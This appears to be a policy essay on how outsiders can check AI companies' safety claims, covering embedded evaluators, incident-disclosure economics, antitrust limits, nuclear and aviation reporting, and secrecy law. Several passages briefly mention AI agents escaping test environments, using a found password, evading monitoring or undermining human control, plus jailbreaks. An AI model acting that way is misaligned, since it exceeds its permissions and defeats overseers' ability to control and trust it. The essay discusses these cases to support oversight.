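Anthropic announced its first arrangement with METR under these commitments on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic could not veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it could still require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In the November assessment, METR could publish its conclusion but not most of its best reasons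 for it.

Anthropic had already chosen a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it expects embedded evaluators to watch models during training, follow decisions about how to use them, and speak directly to staff. They could also report incidents. Anthropic acknowledges there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

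Accenture's independence is more doubtful than METR's. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. It acknowledged that money from a shared pool or a government would be better, but said that neither exists yet. A fund that several developers paid into would at least prevent any one of them from defunding an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

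### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
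- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likes the choice of organisations and is glad that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he argues the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention the September pledge. He reads this as a retreat. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

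Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access and must approve the people Transluce sends.

Evaluators have particular difficulty talking to staff. OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to, and Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to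 deepen these relationships over time.

Even then, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that it declined. The rule is partly sensible, because employees can be wrong and OpenAI may know better. But an employee who mentions something embarrassing can expect OpenAI to hear about it, probably through Apollo's question, which only a few people on the approved list could have prompted. OpenAI had dismissed METR's technical contact weeks earlier, for disputed reasons, so some staff will presumably be careful about what they say.

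OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unflattering. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

In a few respects these terms are better than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers would routinely learn about dropped checks. It can take disagreements to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone other than the executives will know what the executives removed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work essential to the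 pilot.

### Does this make leaks unnecessary?

Embedded evaluators arguably reduce the need for leaks. They understand the evidence, can see more of it than any one leaker, and can ask follow-up questions. If the company can't veto their conclusions, an employee has less reason to risk a career by copying files.

The argument depends on what each company can still withhold:

| Arrangement | What the company can keep from the evaluator | What it can keep from the public | What the evaluator can disclose about this |
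|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four companies | Everything, by leaving | Any non-public fact about itself | Redactions that METR considers highly relevant, but not that a company left |
| METR at Anthropic | Evidence for a check that it drops | Any non-public information | That redactions happened, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Talks with staff who aren't on the list, unless OpenAI agrees | Confidential evidence, and staff statements that nobody confirms | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
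| Transluce at OpenAI | Anything it declines to show | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | What OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The four kinds of company statement from the first section come out rather differently under these terms.

Access to confidential evidence works best for estimating the speed of research. METR needed eleven weeks, a lot of data and several specialists to produce an estimate that is still very uncertain. Reporters with a few leaked charts would probably have done worse, and might have picked the most dramatic one.

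Access gave the public much less information about computing power. METR saw Anthropic's figures and could report with confidence that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That finding is useful, but it doesn't let anyone check a particular figure, as a leaked cloud bill might.

The pilot revealed incidents that companies had not made public, and Apollo plans to publish a report that covers internal use at OpenAI. But nobody has published comparable incident rates for several companies, and METR deliberately avoided inviting such comparisons.

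The weakest case is a safety test that a company finishes late or skips. Suppose Transluce learned, like the engineer in the previous section, that staff were widely using a new model before the company had finished a test it had promised. Transluce could tell the board's safety committee, but it probably couldn't tell the public while the model remained internal, when the information would be most useful. This restriction wouldn't apply to an employee who took the same fact to a newspaper, though all the others still would.

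Access also depends on the company being fairly honest with its evaluators. A company that wanted to mislead them could steer them towards the wrong training run or leave out an awkward file, and they might never notice. Its own employees are the people most likely to know. A leak channel could therefore make access more reliable even if people rarely used it, because executives would have to consider that someone might reveal what the evaluators hadn't seen.

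Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. The lapse covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was at least as embarrassing as most leaks about AI companies. But Anthropic chose when to disclose it and how to describe it, and outsiders can't tell how many similar facts a company has withheld.

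A legislature could also demand the evidence. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story about OpenAI's exit agreements, has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that it should ask for the full version of METR's assessment. A subpoena could obtain the redacted evidence without exposing an employee. It would work much better now than a year ago, because Congress can use METR's table to see roughly what to ask for.

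## Why do rival AI companies share less than rival newspapers?

An AI company that joined a consortium like the ICIJ would share evidence about itself, whereas newspapers in an ICIJ investigation share evidence about others. Most of the other differences between the two cases follow from this.

A newspaper gains from a joint story and loses very little when its partners also do well from it. An AI company that pooled its incident log with its rivals' would learn something useful from theirs, and might get some credit for openness. But if its own log was the worst, the joint report would make that public.

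The company could then lose customers, since a bank choosing between two models would presumably prefer the one that misbehaves less. Safety researchers might leave for a rival with a better record. The company could also lose part of its technical lead, because a detailed incident report may reveal how it trains and supervises its agents.

An AI company would also have to trust whoever holds the evidence. An evaluator like METR sees several developers' secrets within a few months, and its staff will still remember what one company showed them when they visit the next. They may get job offers from the companies they evaluate, as one METR employee did from Anthropic.

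Newspapers keep to an embargo because breaking it could exclude them from the next project. An AI company with a bad record might even be relieved to be excluded.

### Four companies and one bad record

Suppose that four AI companies, A, B, C and D, had 1, 3, 5 and 7 serious incidents last year, all counted the same way. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each company earns $100 million from safety-conscious customers, minus $10 million for each incident they think it had. Customers know that the average is four but not how many incidents each company had, so each company starts by earning $60 million.

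| Company | Incidents | Earnings if nobody discloses | Earnings if all four disclose | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $60 million | $90 million | +$30 million |
| B | 3 | $60 million | $70 million | +$10 million |
| C | 5 | $60 million | $50 million | −$10 million |
| D | 7 | $60 million | $30 million | −$30 million |

The four companies earn $240 million between them whether or not they disclose. Disclosure only moves business from C and D to A and B, so there is no shared gain like the one newspapers get from a joint story. D, which has the worst record, has the most to gain from leaving.

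D might not get away with it, though. Suppose customers know that all four companies had the chance to disclose:

1. A discloses, because it will earn $90 million instead of $60 million.
2. Customers can now work out that the other three had five incidents on average, so each of those would earn $50 million. B can earn $70 million by disclosing, so it does.
3. C and D had six incidents on average and would earn $40 million each. C discloses and earns $50 million.
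4. Only D is left, and customers know it had seven incidents even though it has disclosed nothing.

Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. Real customers are often less suspicious than the theory assumes. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, makers of low-fat salad dressing put the fat content on the bottle, but most makers of the fattiest dressings didn't. The economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry a label, so some shoppers must not have seen the missing label as bad news.

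Unravelling also stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose each company that disclosed lost $15 million because rivals learned from its records. A and B would still disclose. C would keep quiet, because it would earn $40 million by staying silent with D and only $35 million by disclosing. If the cost were more than $30 million, even A would keep quiet.

D's best hope is that customers don't know whether it had the chance to disclose. Suppose four more companies have the same spread of records as A to D but weren't invited to take part, and customers can't tell which companies were invited. A and B disclose as before, which leaves C, D and the four uninvited companies silent. These six had 28 incidents, an average of about 4.7, so each earns about $53 million. That is slightly more than C would earn by disclosing and much more than the $30 million D would otherwise earn.

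In METR's pilot, a company could leave without any announcement. An evaluator could largely fix this problem by publishing a list of every company it had invited. A company that refused could still claim an innocent reason, such as protecting trade secrets, and some would be telling the truth.

### When is it illegal for rivals to share information?

AI companies often cite competition law as a reason for not working together on safety. Felstead (2025) thinks, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that the law may deter them from testing models jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when this would clearly help.

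In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information can break this law even if nobody agrees on a price. If two developers tell each other when they plan to release their next models, each can then delay its own release or a price cut because it knows when the other will launch. Customers are then worse off, even though neither company promised the other anything.

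Using an intermediary doesn't automatically solve this. Agri Stats, an American company, collected data from meat processors and sent them reports comparing them with one another. The Justice Department alleged that the reports helped processors raise prices and cut output, and Agri Stats recently settled, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Turkey producers face similar accusations over their use of the service. The department filed a statement in their case in March without taking a position on who should win (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

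In its complaint against Agri Stats, the department alleged that the reports were recent, and so detailed that processors could often identify one another. It also alleged that Agri Stats refused to sell them to the people buying the meat. A more careful intermediary would do the opposite on each point. American guidance for the health care industry, which other industries also followed, used to set out how. The authorities would not normally object to a survey of prices or wages if it met these conditions:

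- An independent third party ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- Each statistic used data from at least five organisations, and none of them contributed more than 25% of it.
- Nobody could work out a single organisation's figures.

METR's pilot, with four companies, would have been too small to meet the conditions. Combined figures don't hide much in a small group. If an intermediary publishes the combined computing power of two companies, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. With four companies, each can work out the total for the other three. But the conditions were about prices and wages, and a count of old safety incidents is much less likely to help companies overcharge anyone.

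Delay also does more harm in AI than in health care. A wage survey is still useful after three months, but by then it may be too late to act on a warning that agents have found a way out of their test environment.

The American authorities have since withdrawn this guidance, and in late 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, they asked in early 2026 for public comments on new guidelines, with a deadline of 24 April.

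European Union law is at least as strict. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an exchange can be illegal if it reduces uncertainty about how a competitor will behave, and it may be enough that one company passes on sensitive information and another accepts it. Aggregated or older data is safer, and the Commission suggests having a small separate team or an independent trustee handle the rest. An intermediary can also be liable. In 2015, the EU's highest court confirmed that the Commission could fine AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, for helping to organise chemical cartels, even though it didn't sell the chemicals itself.

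In the European competition case most relevant to AI safety, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 over their secret talks with Daimler about AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. The three had told one another how large their AdBlue tanks would be and had avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the tank. AI developers could therefore probably agree on a standard form for incident reports. They would run a much greater legal risk if they told one another how much safety testing they planned and then all did the minimum.

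### What American officials have said about AI

Most of the recent argument in Washington is about a different kind of cooperation, in which companies would agree to slow down. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for rivals to be allowed to do this. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for new regulations, though he was speaking for himself (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

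A lawsuit also accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, potentially harming their paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Eight days after that report, some of the same companies signed the White House accord, promising to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino). Their lawyers presumably want to know exactly what they may discuss at these meetings.

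Officials have given less guidance on sharing evidence. In an April interview, Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). This doesn't tell a company much about what it can share.

Computer security provides a precedent. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies announced that competition law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Congress added a legal exemption the following year, because the agencies' statement couldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a similar exemption for AI. It was written by people who helped develop the proposal behind a bill that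 four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced in July 2026.

The bill would protect companies that share information in good faith on six kinds of risk, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and models that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off. It would probably cover sharing reports of agents that evaded monitoring, but probably not checking a company's statement about computing power, unless the figure related to one of the risks. A company would also have to prove that addressing the risk was its only purpose, which could be difficult if it had shared the evidence partly so that a newspaper could publish it.

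The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed competition experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One expert cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that bidding on price would lead to unsafe work, and the court rejected this defence. So companies can't rely on good intentions if they agree to restrict competition. But sharing a list of past incidents doesn't restrict competition in the way that banning bids does.

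Competition law therefore looks like a good reason for developers not to send one another their release plans, but a weak reason to withhold old incident records from an independent evaluator. An evaluator can collect evidence from each company separately and publish its findings to everyone at once, so that customers learn as much as rivals do. The law is even less of an obstacle to a leak, because the companies haven't agreed to exchange anything. Just Security says antitrust fears are a central factor deterring cooperation, but accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part. Company D would still have the same reason to leave if Congress removed the legal risk.

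### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get around a model's safeguards, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules).
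- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause great harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or operating autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members have shared information of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. It plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier developers.

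When AI companies share information about jailbreaks, they resemble the ICIJ's members, because much of the information is about somebody else. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on another's, and attackers threaten every company. A company that reports a jailbreak loses little, and the others may warn it about the next one.

None of the three categories requires a member to admit that it skipped a safety test or left incidents out of its public count. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information-sharing from incident reporting and calls for clearer legal protections for companies that share. Its director, Meserole (2026), explained in testimony in June that the members' private channel is separate from what the Forum publishes. Even if the Forum gave a consortium access to this channel, the consortium would find very little there to help it check companies'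 statements.

The members have been cautious even in discussing a problem they share. American developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that members had very carefully discussed how to identify distillation, but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of competition law.

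OpenAI and Anthropic went further on their own in 2025, when they tested each other's models for safety problems and published the results. But the International Center for Law & Economics points out that they used only models that were already public. This avoided sharing the most sensitive information, since a rival that tests an unreleased model learns how good it is and roughly when to expect it.

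### Nuclear plants and near misses

Companies in other dangerous industries have shared evidence about their own failures for decades. American electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

INPO's inspectors visit plants, collect operating data and share what they learn with other members. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO also grades each plant. It keeps the grades from the public but has traditionally announced them to a room full of chief executives, who don't want to come last in front of their peers.

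Utilities accept this mainly because they share a reputation. One accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones. Better practices also save money. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive. Insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a plant and what to charge.

A regulator in the background also helps. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing report on its management, and the company's top executives left. Private criticism became much more effective once the plant couldn't reopen without the government's approval.

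Nuclear utilities had little reason to keep secrets from one another when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Most were regional monopolies whose prices the state regulated, so a customer in Georgia couldn't switch to a utility in Pennsylvania. This largely explains why they shared information, but it can't be the whole explanation, because INPO kept its members after many reactors began selling power in competitive markets, starting in the late 1990s. Low competition may have mattered more for starting INPO than for keeping it going.

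Nuclear start-ups are a better comparison for AI companies, and they are less keen to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Several others told Camacho that they might join later. Scott Morris, a former official at the regulator, said such companies question anything that doesn't directly contribute to profits. They also haven't seen how INPO's methods can save them money.

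AI companies might share a reputation too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, worries about the damage that "an AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry. He proposes a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the major developers themselves, to cover catastrophic risks. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a good reason to want the others inspected. Trout expects that governments would have to require the insurance for this to happen. He works for an AI insurance company, so he isn't a neutral observer.

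For smaller incidents, the shared reputation is probably much weaker. People who lose confidence in their local nuclear plant can't easily buy power from a safer one, but chatbot users can switch to another company in a minute, so a company's rivals may even benefit from its incident.

Aviation has a system that collects reports from individuals rather than companies. A crash in December 1974 shows the value of pooling information. A TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and their plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

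The government's aviation regulator set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. Pilots, controllers and others report near misses, and NASA removes their names. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within 10 days. NASA doesn't accept reports of crimes on these terms. According to a pilot's article on CircleID, the individual reports stay confidential, while the database and a regular bulletin are public.

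Airlines compete hard on fares and routes, so the explanation about monopolies doesn't apply to them. But a near miss rarely involves a trade secret. TWA could have learned about the mountain without learning anything about United's prices. Some AI incidents are similar. A report that an agent found a password in an old file and used it would warn other developers without revealing how the agent's developer had trained it, though a report on why the agent did it might reveal a lot about that training.

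Pilots also don't need their airline's permission to report, so NASA's system is an unusual leak channel that the law encourages. An AI version would be harder to set up. The regulator can offer pilots a real benefit because it controls their licences, but AI engineers have no licences and mostly fear their employers, so they would need protection from dismissal instead.

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), incident reporting can promote learning and accountability. INPO and NASA are much better at promoting learning than accountability. They persuade people to be honest by hiding who made the mistake, so the public can't use INPO's grades or NASA's reports to check whether a particular company told the truth.

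## What does national security put out of reach?

Governments also have reasons to keep some evidence about AI secret. Armies and intelligence agencies use frontier models, and some of what a developer knows would help an attacker or a rival state. A consortium would sometimes receive evidence that it couldn't responsibly publish, and occasionally evidence that might be illegal even to keep.

### Three kinds of sensitive material

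People use "national security" for at least three very different kinds of material:

| Kind | Example | What publication could do | Who could recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information about government use | The instructions that soldiers gave a model during a raid | Expose an operation or a spy | Officials with a security clearance |
| Dangerous technical information | Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone run it), or a method for making a virus more deadly | Help a criminal or a rival state | Specialists in that subject |
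| Ordinary company information labelled as security-sensitive | The date of a late safety test | Embarrass the company | A reporter with a good technical adviser |

Only the ordinary company information resembles what the ICIJ usually handles. Most of its big investigations have used private emails, contracts and bank records, and publishing these mainly hurts the people they are about. But publishing a software flaw that an AI model had found and nobody had yet fixed might let someone attack a hospital.

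One document can contain all three kinds of information. Suppose an incident report shows that an agent escaped from its test environment a week before the company said testing had begun. It also lists the exact steps the agent took and mentions that a defence agency was trying out the same model. Reporters would have to sort the report sentence by sentence. They could publish the date, leave out the steps and ask a lawyer about the agency.

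The company knows its own files best but has a reason to exaggerate the danger of releasing them. Officials know what is classified, but they may exaggerate too. A reporter can see a "secret" stamp on a page, but a missing stamp proves little, because the source may have retyped the contents. Judging technical danger takes a biologist or a security engineer with no stake in the company, and even they might miss something. Algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), so one line in a training log could reveal more than a long incident report.

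A consortium can't take back what it publishes, so leaving out technical steps by default would be sensible. It can publish them later if withholding them turns out to be a mistake. Reporters should be much harder to persuade when a company wants to hide a date, a number of incidents or a broken promise.

### Secrecy laws and export controls

The main American law on leaks is the Espionage Act of 1917. Roughly, it punishes anyone who passes on national defence information without permission and has reason to believe that this could harm the United States or help another country. Each count carries up to 10 years in prison, and the law makes no exception for leaks in the public interest. Its wording is broad enough to cover a reporter who publishes the information, but the government has never convicted a newspaper under the Act.

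Prosecutors usually pursue the source, sometimes many years later. In October 2026 they charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over a leak to The New York Times ten years earlier, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). His lawyers say he is innocent. Later that month the FBI arrested a contractor with a top-secret clearance. The authorities accuse him of repeatedly opening intelligence reports outside his duties and sharing information with a journalist, according to the Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026).

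The Espionage Act probably doesn't cover most of an AI company's records. Courts have generally applied it only to information the government itself was keeping secret. That wouldn't include a late safety test on a commercial model, but it could easily include a file about a model the company built for an intelligence agency.

Moving the consortium abroad would help only a little. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Prohibitions on the Publication of Classified Defense Information* (2010) notes that prosecuting foreigners for acts committed entirely overseas raises questions of foreign policy and extradition. But Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, spent more than five years in a British prison fighting extradition to the United States, then pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. Prosecutors had also accused him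 of offering to help crack a password, which a careful consortium would not do.

For technical information, the most worrying precedent comes from nuclear weapons. American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. In 1979 a judge used this rule to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no clearance and had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. There seems to be no such rule for AI yet, but Scher mentions the nuclear one as a precedent for keeping AI research from spreading. A similar law for AI could immediately turn a lot of ordinary company information into state secrets.

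Export controls are another risk because they restrict who may receive certain technology. Showing it to a foreign citizen in California can count as an export, and a wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most capable closed models on the control list, but four months later the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The regulations mostly exempt unclassified information that somebody has published or sent to an editor for publication. A consortium would want legal advice on whether this exemption covers a stolen file. An incident count or a test date is unlikely to be controlled technology.

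Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret without authority if there is a link to a foreign power. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the material is government-protected information and the person's purpose harms the country. Money that a foreign government provided for the purpose can count as the link. This could matter to a consortium that, like the ICIJ, takes some of its money from governments. A general grant probably wouldn't be enough, but a foreign government's grant to investigate one British AI company might be. The Official Secrets Act 1989 can also apply to journalists who pass on an official's leak, even if no foreign power is involved, and it has no public-interest defence.

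China's state-secrets law is much broader. It covers science, technology and the economy as well as defence, and since May 2024 it has also protected "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets. Officials could therefore treat almost any record from a leading AI company as a secret. Giving state secrets to people abroad can lead to a life sentence, or to death in the gravest cases. In 2005 a court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for emailing a website in New York his notes on official instructions about covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

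### The Pentagon Papers and the Snowden documents

American and British newspapers have published large classified leaks all the same, and the sources have paid most of the price.

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave The New York Times most of a secret 7,000-page history of American decisions in Vietnam. He held back four volumes about diplomacy because he didn't want to disrupt peace talks. The newspaper worked on the documents for about three months and published without consulting the government. A court ordered it to stop after three instalments. Ellsberg then got copies to The Washington Post and a series of other papers, so the government had to pursue them one at a time. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers 17 days after the first story.

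The court held only that the government hadn't justified blocking these stories in advance. Some justices suggested that it might still prosecute the newspapers afterwards, though it never did. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed his case in 1973, partly because men working for the White House had burgled his psychiatrist's office. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's side in the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. A consortium should remember this when an official warns of grave damage, but the Pentagon Papers were a history of past decisions, which is much safer to publish than a working method for attacking computers.

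By 2013, when Edward Snowden, who worked for a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, leaked the agency's documents, newspapers were consulting officials before they published. The Washington Post received a 178-page summary of the secret intelligence budget and, after talking to officials, put only summary tables and charts online. That September, officials asked The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, not to publish a story on how the NSA defeated encryption. The newsrooms removed some specific facts and published the rest.

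The encryption story is probably the best model for an AI consortium that holds dangerous technical information. Readers learned that a weakness existed and who was exploiting it, but not how to exploit it themselves. A newsroom can consult officials without obeying them, but doing so reveals what information it has.

British officials had already put pressure on The Guardian that summer. In July 2013 its editors destroyed their own computers to avoid a court case that might have stopped their reporting. Two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched them do it in the basement of the London office. The stories continued because other copies of the files were abroad, and The Guardian soon shared material with its American partners. This is good evidence for the proposal's third claim, that joint publication makes findings hard to suppress.

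Joint publication did not protect Snowden. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act and cancelled his passport, and he has lived in Russia ever since. The charges remained even after an American appeals court ruled in 2020 that the NSA's mass collection of phone records, which he had exposed, was illegal.

### Did the US military use Claude to capture Maduro?

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Reports that they had used Anthropic's Claude appeared about six weeks later. This claim about deployment is a useful test for a consortium because it is important and most of the evidence is classified.

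The Wall Street Journal first reported on 13 February that the US military had used Claude during the Venezuela raid. Its article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) also carried, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the military had used Claude through Palantir, a data company with many defence contracts. The Defense Department declined to comment, and Palantir didn't immediately respond. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the news agency could not immediately verify the story.

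Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation itself as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done or whether Palantir was involved. Readers can't tell whether these sources were the same people who had talked to the Journal, so it is hard to know how much Axios' report adds to the Journal's.

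Some coverage soon dropped the caveats. Eleven days later, a photo caption in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) referred to the raid "in which Claude was used". But in March, NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) still said that NPR had not independently confirmed the Journal's reporting.

Anthropic confirmed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the government used Claude for a wide variety of intelligence work, including at the Defense Department. It would not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation.

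Much of the public argument was about whether Anthropic had asked Palantir about the raid. An unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic had asked in a way that implied disapproval. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, later made a similar allegation under his own name (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir or other partners, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

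Court records from the resulting lawsuits revealed quite a lot more. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a memo in which Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology "in our warfighting systems", which he thought the contract clearly allowed. This comes close to official confirmation that the military used Claude in some operation, though the quoted passage doesn't name one. The government's records don't show whether the Anthropic executive was worried about morality, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Neither side disputed that Amodei later told the department the company had no objection.

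So the military probably used Claude in the raid, but the public doesn't know what for. A leak from Anthropic probably wouldn't reveal this. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the prompts that the department's staff type into Claude. Anthropic also can't see the risk scores that the government's version of Claude gives those prompts. The useful records are on the systems of the department and its contractors, and anyone who leaked them could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act.

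A consortium could have checked Anthropic's own statements more easily. In February the company said it worked closely with its partners "to ensure compliance" with its usage policies, and a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied in all cases. But according to the court order, the policy for defence work was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. Its confidence must have rested mainly on what the department and its partners told it. The statements may have been true, but they could easily have led readers to think Anthropic knew more than it did. An insider could have revealed this without disclosing anything classified.

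Reporters also had to find the right policy. Anthropic's policy for defence work had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, and prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The raid looks like a clear violation of the guidelines the Journal cited, which prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence. But if soldiers had used Claude to summarise intelligence about Maduro's guards, they might well have stayed within the defence policy.

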